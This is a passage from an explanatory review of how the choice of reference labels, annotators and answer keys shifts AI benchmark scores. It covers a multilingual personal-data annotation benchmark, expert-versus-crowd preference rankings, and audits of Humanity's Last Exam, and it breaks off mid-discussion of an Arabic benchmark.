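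In *SCICONVBENCH*, Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to more realistic requests. They took well-defined problems in areas such as fluid mechanics and materials science, and either removed something essential or inserted a contradiction. Review and filtering left 1,142 altered requests. The model can ask a simulated user one question at a time before it writes out the full task. An LLM judge then checks whether the model fixed the planted problems and whether it raised them with the user first. Reviewers who hadn't written the altered request confirmed that each case had one clear resolution. Compared with merging several experts' lists, this removes most of the disagreement before scoring begins.

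Even with planted problems, a model can ask a sensible question that isn't on the list. In one case, the user wants to apply Bernoulli's equation to a hydraulic jump, where fast shallow water suddenly becomes slow and deep. The equation assumes that no energy is lost, but a jump loses a lot. Gemini 2.5 Pro pointed this out, then asked whether the channel bed was horizontal. That question is fair because a slope changes the calculation, but it wasn't on the list. The human rater gave the model a precision of 0.5. GPT-5.2, as an alternative judge, gave it 0 and also gave it no credit for raising the planted problem.

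Experts could also disagree when checking the judge, but the benchmark used only one expert for this step. The expert, who had graduate training in computational science, rated 80 of Gemini's conversations without seeing the judge's scores. The main judge agreed with the expert in 87.5% of cases on whether the final task was right, but in only 71.2% on whether the model had got there by raising the problems with the user. The 80 cases were deliberately chosen to include many difficult ones, so agreement over the whole benchmark may be higher. *Multimodal QUD* (2026), a study of questions about scientific figures, includes a similar but cleverer check. One expert saw a human rating and the judge's rating of the same question, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie. Ties were the most common verdict on all seven scales, at 46% to 92%. This design tests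 whether the judge's rating is acceptable rather than whether it matches the human rating exactly, but it also depends on one expert's opinion.

In SciConvBench, the judge and the expert agreed on 71.2% of the 80 conversations and differed on the other 23. Some of those differences must be the judge's mistakes, but in others a second expert might have sided with the judge. Somasekharan and colleagues say that their figures don't estimate agreement between experts, and they suggest having several people rate the same 80 cases next.

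## A personal-data benchmark: the same output scored against two references

To measure how much of a score comes from the reference set, a researcher needs one fixed output and two complete reference sets for the same items. Most builders publish only the final set, but Kulshreshtha and colleagues at Centific, a data company, had the annotation record of a benchmark for finding personal information in text. Their October 2026 results appear in the arithmetic above.

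The benchmark contains 24,939 customer-service prompts in Hindi, Portuguese, Polish, Swedish, Chinese and Arabic. A prompt might ask a model to summarise an insurance claim or make a note more formal. The task is to mark all the personal data in each prompt, such as names, phone numbers and passport numbers, usually so that software can remove it. For each item, an annotator records its type and the characters where it starts and ends. The marked text is called a span.

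### Two annotators and two reference sets

Two annotators, A and B, independently labelled nearly every prompt. The record doesn't identify individuals, so "A" and "B" may each stand for many people. A third pass then settled some of the disagreements, and the company shipped the result as the benchmark's reference set. Separately, expert reviewers relabelled 10.5% of the prompts from scratch. Kulshreshtha and colleagues ran their comparison on the 2,628 prompts that, after removing duplicates, had both a shipped reference and a reviewers' reference.

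Agreement between the two annotators was measured with F1, which is twice the number of spans both marked, divided by the number one marked plus the number the other marked. The result is the same whichever annotator is treated as the reference. Kappa was not used because annotators can start and end a span anywhere, so there is no fixed number of chances to agree. F1 over the whole benchmark was 79.6 out of 100, ranging from 71.7 in Arabic to 87.8 in Chinese.

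### How Annotator A's answers became the reference

Disagreements were supposed to go to a third pass, but it covered only 65% to 85% of the prompts on which A and B differed. For the rest, the pipeline kept A's answers and dropped B's in 98.7% of cases. Nobody had documented this default, and users of the released labels couldn't have noticed it. It determined the reference for 10.6% of all prompts, or about a quarter of those with a disagreement. When a disagreement went to the third pass, the released reference matched B exactly in 42.3% of cases and A in 38.5%, so the preference for A came from the default.

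The record shows which prompts got a third pass but not the rule that selected them. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (Meena, Skubisz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same company, suggests a possible rule. It describes a very similar project, with many of the same languages, in which no expert decided between two annotators if their agreement reached about 85%. If this benchmark used the same rule, two annotators who agreed on nine personal details out of ten would have counted as agreeing, and the software would still have had to choose a version of the tenth.

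On the 2,628 audited prompts, the shipped reference was identical to A's labelling 83.4% of the time and to B's 76.1% of the time, and it was identical to at least one of them on 94.9%. From these figures we can work out how the prompts divide:

| Shipped reference is identical to | Share of audited prompts |
|---|---|
| Both annotators (who agreed) | 64.6% |
| A only | 18.8% |
| B only | 11.5% |
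| Neither | 5.1% |

On 18.8% of prompts, the shipped reference is a copy of annotator A's answers, so A gets full marks regardless of quality and B loses marks for every difference. B has the same advantage on 11.5% of prompts. Kulshreshtha and colleagues call this self-scoring. The reviewers' reference favors neither annotator overall, since it matched each of them on 70.5% of prompts.

### What happened when the reviewers' answers replaced the shipped ones

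Kulshreshtha and colleagues scored each annotator's labels against both references, as if the labels were a system's output. They used F1 and counted a span as correct only if its start, end and type all matched the reference.

| | Shipped reference | Reviewers' reference | Change | 95% confidence interval for the size of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's score | 91.62 | 86.67 | −4.95 | 3.23 to 6.27 |
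| B's score | 88.79 | 86.79 | −2.00 | 0.26 to 3.37 |
| A's lead over B | 2.83 | −0.12 | −2.95 | 1.97 to 3.87 |

If the reviewers marked about as many spans as A did, a fall of 4.95 points means about 450 of A's 9,101 spans lost their match, or roughly one for every six prompts.

The shipped reference combined agreed answers, adjudicated answers and, by default, A's answers, while the reviewers' reference was labelled from scratch, so merging did not cause the fall in the score. The two references differed on 22.0% of the prompts, but reviewers can also make mistakes or follow a debatable convention, so the fall does not prove that the shipped reference was wrong.

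The last row of the table gives what the researchers call the interaction, which is how much the comparison between A and B depends on the reference. A's score fell 2.95 points more than B's when the reviewers' reference replaced the shipped one. An equal drop would have meant only that the reviewers' reference was harder to match. Someone using the shipped reference would have concluded that A was the better labeller, while someone using the reviewers' would have concluded that A and B were tied.

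In Hindi, A led B by 3.97 points on the shipped reference but trailed by 1.30 on the reviewers' reference. The interval for A's lead on the reviewers' reference runs from −4.39 to +1.55, so these data don't show that B was better at Hindi. However, A's lead did change between the two references, by 5.27 points with an interval of 2.64 to 8.05. After a correction for 14 such tests, this change remained statistically significant for Hindi, Portuguese and all languages together, but not for any of the other four languages separately.

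Swedish is the exception that Kulshreshtha and colleagues discuss most. A's score fell by only 0.78 points, with an interval of −6.58 to +7.42 for the change. They call this a clean null result and explain that the Swedish reviewers also matched A more often than B, by 5.3 percentage points. If both references agree more often with A than with B, swapping one for the other shouldn't change A's score much.

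This explanation fits the rest of the Swedish data poorly. The shipped Swedish reference matched A more often than B by 12.9 points, the widest gap of any language, so the exchange still removed 7.6 points of A's advantage, about the same as in the six languages together. B's score also rose by 2.75 points, so A's lead shrank by 3.53 points, more than the overall figure. The interval for A's score includes a fall of five points. The Swedish result looks more like a noisy measurement than evidence that the reference made no difference.

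### How much of the change is self-scoring?

To check, Kulshreshtha and colleagues removed every prompt on which the shipped reference was identical to either annotator's labelling. On the remaining 135 prompts, A's lead under the shipped reference was −0.09 points and the interaction was 0.10. We would expect these results if copying explained everything, but the interval for the interaction runs from −2.81 to +2.94, so the researchers rightly treat the check as inconclusive. The sample is also strange because it leaves out every prompt on which the annotators and the shipped reference all agreed.

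The researchers could use the record for a better test by rebuilding the shipped reference, choosing at random between the two annotators' versions wherever the default had kept A's. Copying annotations into the reference would still raise both annotators' scores, but by similar amounts. If A's lead still depended on which reference was used, something other than the default would have to be responsible.

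The researchers found 11 duplicated items where the reviewer's labels were an exact copy of one annotator's and shared nothing with the other's. These made up only 22 rows, or 0.8% of the audited data, but under one way of handling duplicates they made the lead in Chinese appear to reverse, so the researchers excluded them.

The same thing can happen with a model's output if the people who write the references see it first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked crowd workers to label the themes in 200 excerpts from conversations about COVID-19 and vaccines, and used the majority vote of five workers per excerpt as the reference. The same GPT-4 labels had an F1 of 0.47 against workers who had labelled alone and 0.79 against workers who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. A majority vote couldn't remove the bias, because all five workers had seen the same suggestions.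 Experts might be harder to sway, and Schroeder and colleagues suggest testing this.

Corrections to a reference set can favour one model in a less obvious way. OpenAI (2026) describes such corrections in the model card for its Privacy Filter, a small model that marks personal data. OpenAI reviewed spans that the filter had marked but that were not labelled in the dataset. GPT-5.4 classified about 10,000 of them as personal data, and people agreed on all 100 that they checked. When OpenAI stopped counting these spans as errors, the filter's F1 rose from 0.926 to 0.942.

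These corrections are probably right, but they came only from the filter's detections and could only raise its score. OpenAI also tried reviewing spans that the dataset had marked and the filter had not, but GPT-5.4 agreed with people on only 85% of those, so the company left their labels unchanged. As with the pooled critical questions, another model could still lose points for valid detections that the filter had missed.

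### When a different boundary counts as an error

When A and B marked the same stretch of text, they gave it the same type 96.7% of the time. Many of their differences were about where a span should begin or end. In one of the paper's invented examples, one annotator marks "+46 70 000 00 00" and the other leaves out the country code. If the reference includes the code, exact matching counts the shorter version as a failure, even though both annotators found the phone number.

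Exact-match scoring counts a boundary error as two failures. Suppose a reference contains four spans, and a model marks three exactly but leaves the country code off the fourth, a phone number. The shortened number matches nothing, which lowers precision, and the full number counts as missed, which lowers coverage. F1 is 2 × 3 / (4 + 4) = 75%. If the model had ignored the phone number, F1 would have been 2 × 3 / (3 + 4) = 86%. Manning (2006), in *Doing Named Entity Recognition?*, pointed out this problem for software that finds names in text, and noted that some boundary errors only reflect inconsistent annotators. For example, one biology dataset included the word "human" in a gene's name in one phrase and left it out in another.

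In *REDACT*, Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) ran five detectors on 1,000 texts and scored the outputs twice, once accepting any overlap with a reference span of the same type and once requiring exact boundaries. Under the exact rule, the F1 of OpenAI's Privacy Filter dropped from 0.512 to 0.171, while that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 dropped only from 0.636 to 0.602. GLiNER, an open model, dropped from 0.320 to 0.293, which put it ahead of the filter on exact matches. A model that consistently places span boundaries differently from the reference could do badly on the exact score while finding most of the personal data.

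*Mind the Gap* (2026) accepts any overlap because it is often unclear whether, for example, a place name should include the state abbreviation. But it warns that the resulting scores are optimistic for redaction, where software has to hide the whole span. If a tool blacks out "12 Harbour Road" and leaves "Flat 4B" visible, part of the address has leaked. Builders could publish both scores so that readers can see how much depends on the boundaries.

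Kulshreshtha and colleagues' figures don't establish their claim that A and B disagree mostly about boundaries. Their more relaxed metric, which ignores type but still requires exact boundaries, raises agreement only from 79.6 to 82.2. The remaining 18 points could come from shifted boundaries or from spans that one annotator overlooked, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two. Meena and colleagues report that some annotators found no personal information in texts that clearly contained some, so oversights probably account for part of the gap.

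A score for partial matches would have helped. The benchmark's original evaluation had one, but the code searched for exact strings, and the partial and exact scores were identical in all 24 sets of results.

### The reference-sensitivity band

Kulshreshtha and colleagues propose that builders publish a reference-sensitivity band next to each benchmark's scores, to show how far a score can move when only the reference changes. A builder who has kept the annotation record can compute one without any new labelling:

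1. Take the items that have at least two complete references, each of which a reasonable builder might have adopted.
2. Score the same outputs against each reference and note how far each score moves.
3. Draw a new sample of the same size from the items, with replacement, and recalculate. Repeat this many times (2,000 in the paper) to get a 95% confidence interval for each movement. The builder should draw whole prompts, because spans from the same text aren't independent.
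4. Report the upper end of the interval for the largest overall movement.

The band for this benchmark is 6.3 F1 points, based on A's score. Because self-scoring inflates that figure, the researchers also give a band of 3.4 points, based on B's score. A's overall lead on the shipped reference is 2.83 points, which is smaller than either band.

The researchers note that the band does not test whether a difference between two models is real, because a new reference can move both models' scores in the same direction. In Chinese, for instance, A's score fell by 7.06 points and B's by 6.04, so the gap between them changed by only 1.02. The change in the gap is more useful for comparing models, and the researchers recommend publishing it as well.

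They also suggest an even simpler check, counting how often the released reference is identical to each annotator's labelling. A builder who had done this would have seen the 83.4% and 76.1% and could have looked for the reason. Outsiders could run the same check if builders followed the older advice in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* to publish each annotator's labels along with the final set.

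### Would a model's score move as much?

The outputs in this study were human annotations, and the pipeline had copied them into the reference. A pipeline wouldn't normally copy in a model's output, so a model's score might change less. But A and B worked from the same guidelines, and the score of a model that annotates differently might change more.

A model can also benefit indirectly if it has learned the same conventions as the people or software that made the reference. Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, give an example from NVIDIA's Nemotron-PII dataset, whose labels don't separately mark an IP address (the number that identifies a device on a network) when it is part of a web address. On texts with IP addresses, NVIDIA's own detector, trained on another part of the dataset, had 99.5% coverage under the original labels but 72.1% under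 new labels that also marked IP addresses within web addresses. Coverage for Hsu and Berlin's own detector fell only from 99.9% to 98.6%.

The largest change in their results was much bigger and in the opposite direction. The AI4Privacy dataset often labels a number as personal data when nothing in the text indicates what it is. For example, it labels the number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!" as a passport number. The new labels dropped many such cases, and the coverage of Hsu and Berlin's detector for social security numbers rose from 23.7% to 92.3%. Their detector was trained on labels made the same way as the new reference, which surely helped. But the coverage of NVIDIA's detector, which was not trained on such labels, also rose, from 12.6% to 49.4%.

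So the scores of real models can move by far more than five points when the reference changes. However, these changes were in coverage, not F1, and a language model, GPT-5 Mini, wrote the new labels using new definitions of what to mark. Hsu and Berlin changed the task to some extent, whereas the Centific reviewers did the same task as A and B.

The Centific study covers one company's pipeline, and client contracts prevent the company from releasing the texts, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the reviewers' sample was random. Agreement between A and B was higher on the audited prompts (84.5) than on the whole benchmark (79.6), which suggests that the sample was easier than average and that the effect on the full benchmark could be larger.

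Marking spans is also a fairly constrained task, because the personal information is already in the text and two careful people will mostly find the same names and numbers. Free-form answers leave much more room for legitimate differences. *References Matter* (2025) examines the same question for summaries, where human-written references vary considerably, but a study of phone numbers and addresses can't show how large the effect is there.

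## Preference benchmarks: many changed verdicts, the same ranking

Switching reference sets erased one annotator's lead in the personal-data benchmark, but people usually use benchmarks to see how several models rank. Some preference benchmarks have verdicts from two groups of annotators on the same model outputs, which makes it possible to test whether switching annotators changes the ranking.

### From preferences to a ranking

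A pairwise preference is a person's verdict on which of two responses to the same prompt is better, or whether they are tied. Benchmark builders collect thousands of these verdicts and rank the models by win rate, the share of its comparisons that a model wins, usually counting a tie as half a win. Nobody writes a reference answer, but the verdicts serve as one when researchers check whether an LLM judge picks the same winners as people.

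In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare six models' responses to MT-Bench's 80 two-part questions. MultiPref, a newer dataset, has 10,461 comparisons, also between six models. Two crowd workers and two experts judged each comparison. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes the experts as people with a graduate degree in the relevant field.

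Kendall's tau measures how similar two rankings of the same models are. Take every possible pair of models, and let C be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and D the number that they put in opposite orders. With n models,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

A tau of 1 means two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Six models make 15 pairs, so if two neighbours swap places, tau drops to (14 − 1) / 15 = 0.87. With more models, tau can be high even when many pairs change order. *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day* (Breck, Burger and colleagues) covers a NIST question-answering evaluation with 41 sets of system outputs. It gives an average tau of 0.956 between rankings based on one assessor per question and the adjudicated ranking. At that value, about 18 of the 820 pairs changed order.

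Weak systems also raise tau, since almost any set of judges will rank them at the bottom. When *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) left out the weakest 15 of 75 search systems, tau between the rankings from human and AI judgments fell from 0.89 to 0.84.

### Experts against crowd workers

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) tested whether it matters if experts or crowd workers judge the models. Two annotators from each group labelled each comparison as a win for the first response, a win for the second or a tie. The study uses each group's majority label, which exists only when its two annotators agree, and the two experts disagreed 50.1% of the time. Jha therefore based the main analysis on the 2,885 comparisons (27.6%) on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers.

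Even on these, the experts' label differed from the crowd workers' on 23.6% of comparisons. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2%, or about 265 comparisons, and one group called a tie on the other 14.4%. The results were similar for MT-Bench, where Jha compared the benchmark's authors with the experts they had recruited. Their labels differed on 30.5% of 246 unanimous cases, and they chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

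Jha calls the 9.2% a floor because items on which both groups are unanimous are probably easier. Across all 10,461 comparisons, the figure depends on how the researcher counts a split group. If a split counts as a tie, 2.5% of comparisons have opposite winners, which is the same 265 cases divided by a larger total. If a split counts as a win for the first response whenever either annotator chose it, and for the second otherwise, the figure is 29.8%.

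It isn't clear how much of this is due to expertise. Two experts disagree half the time, so two pairs of people would often contradict each other even if all four came from the same group. An easy check is to pair each expert with a crowd worker and count how often the two mixed pairs name opposite winners. If that also came to about 9%, the verdicts would depend on which individuals the builders hired but not on whether they were experts.

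In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied a sample of MultiPref comparisons on which annotators disagreed. They found that response length played a part in 38% of them and errors in only 14%. For example, one prompt was about whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators had to choose between a 356-word response and a 53-word one.

Yet Jha found the same ranking of the six models with either group's labels, on both datasets. Many of the changed verdicts cancelled out. If experts prefer model X in 100 comparisons where the crowd prefers Y, and prefer Y in another 100 where the crowd prefers X, 200 verdicts differ but both models' win rates stay the same.

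### Why six models are a weak test

The changed verdicts didn't cancel out completely. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed the models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Some of that is noise. Each model appears in about 3,500 comparisons, and under the rule that gives a 29.8% disagreement rate, disagreements in random directions would move a win rate by about 1 point.

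Two neighbouring models swap places if the difference between their shifts is larger than the gap between them. Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. The gaps, from the top of the ranking to the bottom, were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. If the shifts follow a normal distribution, the two models that were 0.8 points apart had a 38% chance of swapping. Jha also repeatedly resampled the comparisons and ranked the models with each group's labels, and the two rankings differed in 28% of the resamples. The unchanged ranking was the most likely result, but a different one wouldn't have been surprising.

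Models on larger leaderboards are closer together. Jha calculated the chance that changing the annotators would change at least one model's rank if more models were spread evenly over the same range of win rates, about 20 points. The chance was 28% for six models, 86% for ten and 99.97% for twenty. The calculation assumes that the shifts in win rate are normally distributed, independent across models and as large as in MultiPref.

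Jha's reason for trusting this extrapolation, that its figure for six models matches the 28% from resampling, looks like a coincidence. The calculation used even gaps of 4 points, while the resampling used the real gaps. With the real gaps, the calculation gives a 38% chance of a swap for the closest pair alone and about 60% for all the pairs together. The two methods also measure different things, since resampling changes the comparisons but keeps the same annotators, while the calculation uses hypothetical new shifts.

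If we shrink the shifts until the calculation gives 28% for the real gaps, the chance falls to about 25% for ten evenly spaced models but is still about 98% for twenty. So the 86% could be far too high, but Jha's conclusion about large leaderboards holds up well.

Counting a ranking as changed if even one place differs is also a strict standard. Even on Jha's original assumptions, a change of annotators would reverse an average of only about two of the 45 pairs in a ten-model ranking, for a tau of about 0.9. Those reversals matter a lot to someone who wants to know which model is first, but much less to someone who wants to avoid the bad ones.

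Public leaderboards are much more crowded. On 22 November 2026, Arena (2026), which ranks models by user votes, listed 427 models. Those in 5th to 15th place were within 14 rating points of each other. On the usual Elo scale, a 14-point lead means winning about 52% of direct comparisons, so these eleven models span a range about as wide as the typical shift in Jha's data. Arena gives the 15th-place model a plausible range of 7th to 33rd, which accounts only for the limited number of votes, not for a different kind of voter.

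In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 models. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. One Mistral model came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. But participants chose their own topics, so the age groups may have differed in what they asked as well as in what they liked.

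An older translation study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021), avoids that problem because crowd workers and professional translators rated translations of the same texts on the same seven-point scale. It compared ten sets of translations, some by human translators, for each of two language pairs. For English to German, the two groups ranked the sets similarly, with a tau of about 0.87 by my reading of the published ranks.

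For Chinese to English, tau was only about 0.2. The professionals ranked the crowd workers' top system seventh, and the crowd workers ranked the professionals' second choice, a human translation, seventh. The crowd's average scores for all ten sets ranged from 4.83 to 5.11, so small differences in taste or attention could easily reorder them.

### STABLEVAL and rankings that shift

*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict Jha, reporting that rankings based on majority votes shift with the choice of annotators. It proposes estimating how each annotator tends to grade, for example how often that person marks a correct response as only partly correct. The method then uses everyone's grades to estimate the probability that a response is incorrect, partly correct or correct, and gives the model the expected credit instead of the majority's verdict.

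One of their datasets is MT-Bench, with the same six models that Jha ranked. They turned wins, ties and losses into grades of correct, partly correct and incorrect, and scored each model under both rules:

| Model | Majority vote | STABLEVAL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.1 | 84.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 78.1 | 84.0 |
| Claude-v1 | 74.4 | 77.8 |
| Vicuna-13B | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| Alpaca-13B | 15.0 | 29.0 |
| LLaMA-13B | 8.4 | 13.1 |

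The new rule raised every score, by up to 14.4 points, without changing the ranking. On another dataset, made up of news summaries, it lowered one system's score by 2.2 points and raised the other's by 4.4.

The shifting ranks come from a separate test, in which Bonagiri and colleagues repeatedly re-ranked the models using random subsets of the 65 MT-Bench annotators. A model's best and worst ranks differed by an average of one place under majority voting and 0.67 places under STABLEVAL.

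Jha replaced one whole group of annotators with another, which shows whether the groups have different tastes. Bonagiri and colleagues removed people at random from a single group, which leaves fewer verdicts per response and so adds noise even if everyone has the same tastes. The two sets of MT-Bench results are compatible. The top two models are only a point apart under majority voting, so removing a few annotators can swap them. Jha's own 95% interval for tau on MT-Bench runs from 0.73 to 1, which allows for two reversed pairs.

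The largest ranking change in the STABLEVAL paper is on a set of medical summaries, where five of six systems changed rank when STABLEVAL replaced majority voting. But that dataset has only two annotators and 39 summaries, four to eight per system. Subsampling it also moved the ranks slightly more under STABLEVAL than under majority voting, so the dataset is poor evidence for either rule.

### What "agrees with humans" means

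The changed verdicts don't cancel out for anyone who uses them one at a time, as researchers do when they test an LLM judge. Jha gave three judges 2,500 MultiPref comparisons each, showing every pair of responses in both orders. The table covers the comparisons where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% |
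| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd, by 3.7 to 6.9 points, and each confidence interval excludes zero. On the main measure Jha chose in advance, which includes the comparisons where order mattered, the differences were only 2.2 to 4.3 points, and two of the three intervals included zero. Ties could also explain part of the difference. A judge that rarely declares a tie will agree less with whichever group declares more ties, so it would help to see the results without ties.

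Earlier studies differ on whether LLM judges agree more with lay users than with experts. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), a judge agreed with lay users on 80% of comparisons in dietetics and mental health, more than it did with specialists. But in *Chatbot Arena* (2024), GPT-4 agreed with crowd users 75.6% of the time and with two experts 76.3% to 81.0% of the time. Judges may not generally agree more with lay users, but the choice of annotators can change a judge's agreement score by several percentage points.

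The treatment of ties can change the agreement rate much more. Zheng and colleagues found that, with ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of MT-Bench verdicts, compared with 81% between two people. With ties included, those figures fall to 66% and 63%. Anyone reporting that a judge "agrees with humans" should therefore state who the humans were, how ties were handled, and how often the humans agreed with each other. The 46.9% in the table, for example, is only slightly below the 49.9% agreement among MultiPref's experts.

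The judges' own inconsistency was a bigger problem than the choice of annotators. Swapping the order of the two responses reversed the first Qwen judge's preference on 44.6% of comparisons and the other two judges' preferences on about 24%. In another test, Jha changed only a judge's required answer format, and its new verdicts matched its old ones on just 47.2% of 500 comparisons.

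## Humanity's Last Exam and other audits: when experts revise the answer key

When experts recheck questions that have one short, checkable answer, they dispute a sizeable share of the reference answers. Such questions should leave much less room for disagreement than choices between two chatbot responses, where people will always differ on some matters of taste. If two chemists get different masses for the same molecule, for example, they can usually find out who made a mistake. Revising the reference answers has also moved models' scores further than switching annotators did in the preference benchmarks.

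### One exam, several disagreement rates

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from dozens of academic subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI collected them from specialists and released them in 2025. *Nature* published the paper in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (Phan, 2026). Every question is closed-ended, so a grader only has to compare the final answer with the reference.

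Other specialists reviewed the submitted questions, but they didn't have to verify an answer in full if that would take more than five minutes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) therefore reports two later audits of 200 questions each. When an auditor disputed a reference answer, the question's author could reply. The exam's builders used the first audit to find and fix common kinds of faulty question, then drew a new sample for the second. They estimate that experts disagree with the reference answer on 15.4% of the public questions. If that estimate rests on one sample of 200, its margin of error is about plus or minus 5 percentage points.

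The right of reply is sensible, because auditors of very hard questions make mistakes too, and the question's author may be the only person who can point them out. But it can only lower the number of answers judged wrong, because nobody objects when an auditor wrongly accepts a bad answer.

An outside audit in 2025 gave a higher figure for chemistry and biology. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search the scientific literature, examined the text-only questions in those subjects and reported that published research directly contradicts the answers to 29% of them, give or take 3.7 percentage points. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis and then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

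Phan and colleagues responded with their own review of reference answers in biology, chemistry and health. Experts disputed about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count an answer as disputed. Both percentages come from the same verdicts, combined under different rules.

Phan and colleagues point out that the one-dissenter rule is close to FutureHouse's approach, so the choice of rule probably explains much of the gap between 18% and 29%. The standard of evidence also differed. A paper that contradicts an answer doesn't prove it wrong, especially at the edge of a field, where papers contradict each other. Some of the disagreement on health questions may also come from differences of judgment, since physicians often disagree about what a good medical answer needs.

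The builders also ran a bug bounty, inviting the public to report errors, and started HLE-Rolling, a version they can keep updating. Anyone who quotes a score from a rolling benchmark should give the version, because the reference answers may change between versions.

### Why a hard exam collects wrong answers

Part of the explanation is that the builders kept only questions that leading models had failed. A question with a wrong reference answer passes this filter easily, because a model that answers it correctly is marked wrong.

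Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong references, and the models can answer 80% of the sound ones. The filter keeps 190 of the 950 sound questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to about 21%. Human reviewers will catch some of the bad questions afterwards, but five minutes is a short time to check a problem meant to challenge a specialist.

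The same filter would work on any benchmark that selects for difficulty. It also means the error rates here shouldn't be applied to ordinary exams, where a good student is expected to get most questions right.

### What happened to the scores after revision

In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company Alibaba published *HLE-Verified*, a revision of the whole exam. Outside experts checked each question, its answer and the accompanying explanation. The team also had several models attempt every question eight times and compared their answers with the reference. In-house experts then decided on each question and passed 668 unchanged.

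When a question looked repairable, two expert teams independently proposed corrections, models generated more, and in-house experts adjudicated by choosing among the proposals or combining them into a final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 stayed in the set with the label "uncertain". Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but some of the revised questions had errors only in the explanation, which do not affect a model's score.

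The table gives accuracy on the text-only questions, averaged over five attempts. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or reference answer changed.

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
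| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

Every model gained, by 7.8 to 11.5 points overall, and the ranking stayed the same apart from a broken tie. The size of a gain depends on two things. Let e be the share of questions that the experts changed, m the model's accuracy on those questions before the change, and c its accuracy on them afterwards. If nothing else moves,

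change in score = e × (c − m)

So correcting references raises a model's score if the model gives the new answer more often than it gave the old one. For Gemini 3 Pro, 7.8 = e × (48.9 − 19.0), so e, the share of questions changed, is about 26%. The same calculation gives 26% for four of the other models, and 24% and 29% for the remaining two. The team seems to have changed the wording or the answer of about a quarter of the text-only questions, well above the builders' 15.4%. The two figures needn't conflict, since a reviewer may tidy up a question's notation without disputing its answer.

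Some of the corrections are clearly right. One chemistry question gave the wrong molecular masses, so its equations had no solution. With the correct masses, three copies of a protein and three of a lipid together weigh 101,553 daltons, and the lipid's mass of 1,501 daltons identifies it as cardiolipin.

Another repair is more debatable. Speculative decoding speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose the next words, which a target model then accepts or rejects. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The original answer was "less than 1", because graphics chips calculate slightly different probabilities in the two roles. The reviewers changed it to exactly 1, because a word's chance of acceptance is the smaller of 1 and the ratio of the two models' probabilities, which is 1 for identical models. That is correct in theory, but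 an engineer who has run this check on real hardware could defend the original answer. The engineer would agree with the reviewers on the mathematics but disagree about whether the question was about the algorithm itself or how it runs on hardware.

The repaired questions were also easier for both models. From the table and the 26% share, Grok's accuracy comes to about 24% on the questions the team left alone, compared with 43% on the repaired ones. For GPT-5.2, the figures are about 40% and 52%. This is expected, because an easy question could pass the exam's difficulty filter only if something was wrong with it, and fixing the fault makes it easy again.

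A less comfortable explanation is that the experts may have drifted towards answers that models tend to give, because models helped to find the faults and propose the repairs. Zhai and colleagues treat the models' output as supporting evidence and leave the decision to people, but people can defer to a suggestion without noticing. The published scores aren't enough to separate the two explanations. They do offer some reassurance that Alibaba didn't favour its own model, since Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, less than the average of 9.2 for the other six models. The team could test for drift towards models in general by giving a random sample of the repaired questions to experts who have seen no model output.

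### Letting models choose what the experts recheck

Rechecking thousands of questions is expensive, so builders often use model outputs to choose which ones to recheck. Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Task, Multi-Discipline Benchmark for Evaluating Large Language Models*, did this for IslamicTurathBench, which has 3,465 questions in Arabic on classical Islamic scholarship. Recognised scholars in this tradition often give different valid answers to the same broad question. The builders mostly avoided this problem by naming the source, author or school in the question. For 32 open questions, they accepted several answers from a fixed list.

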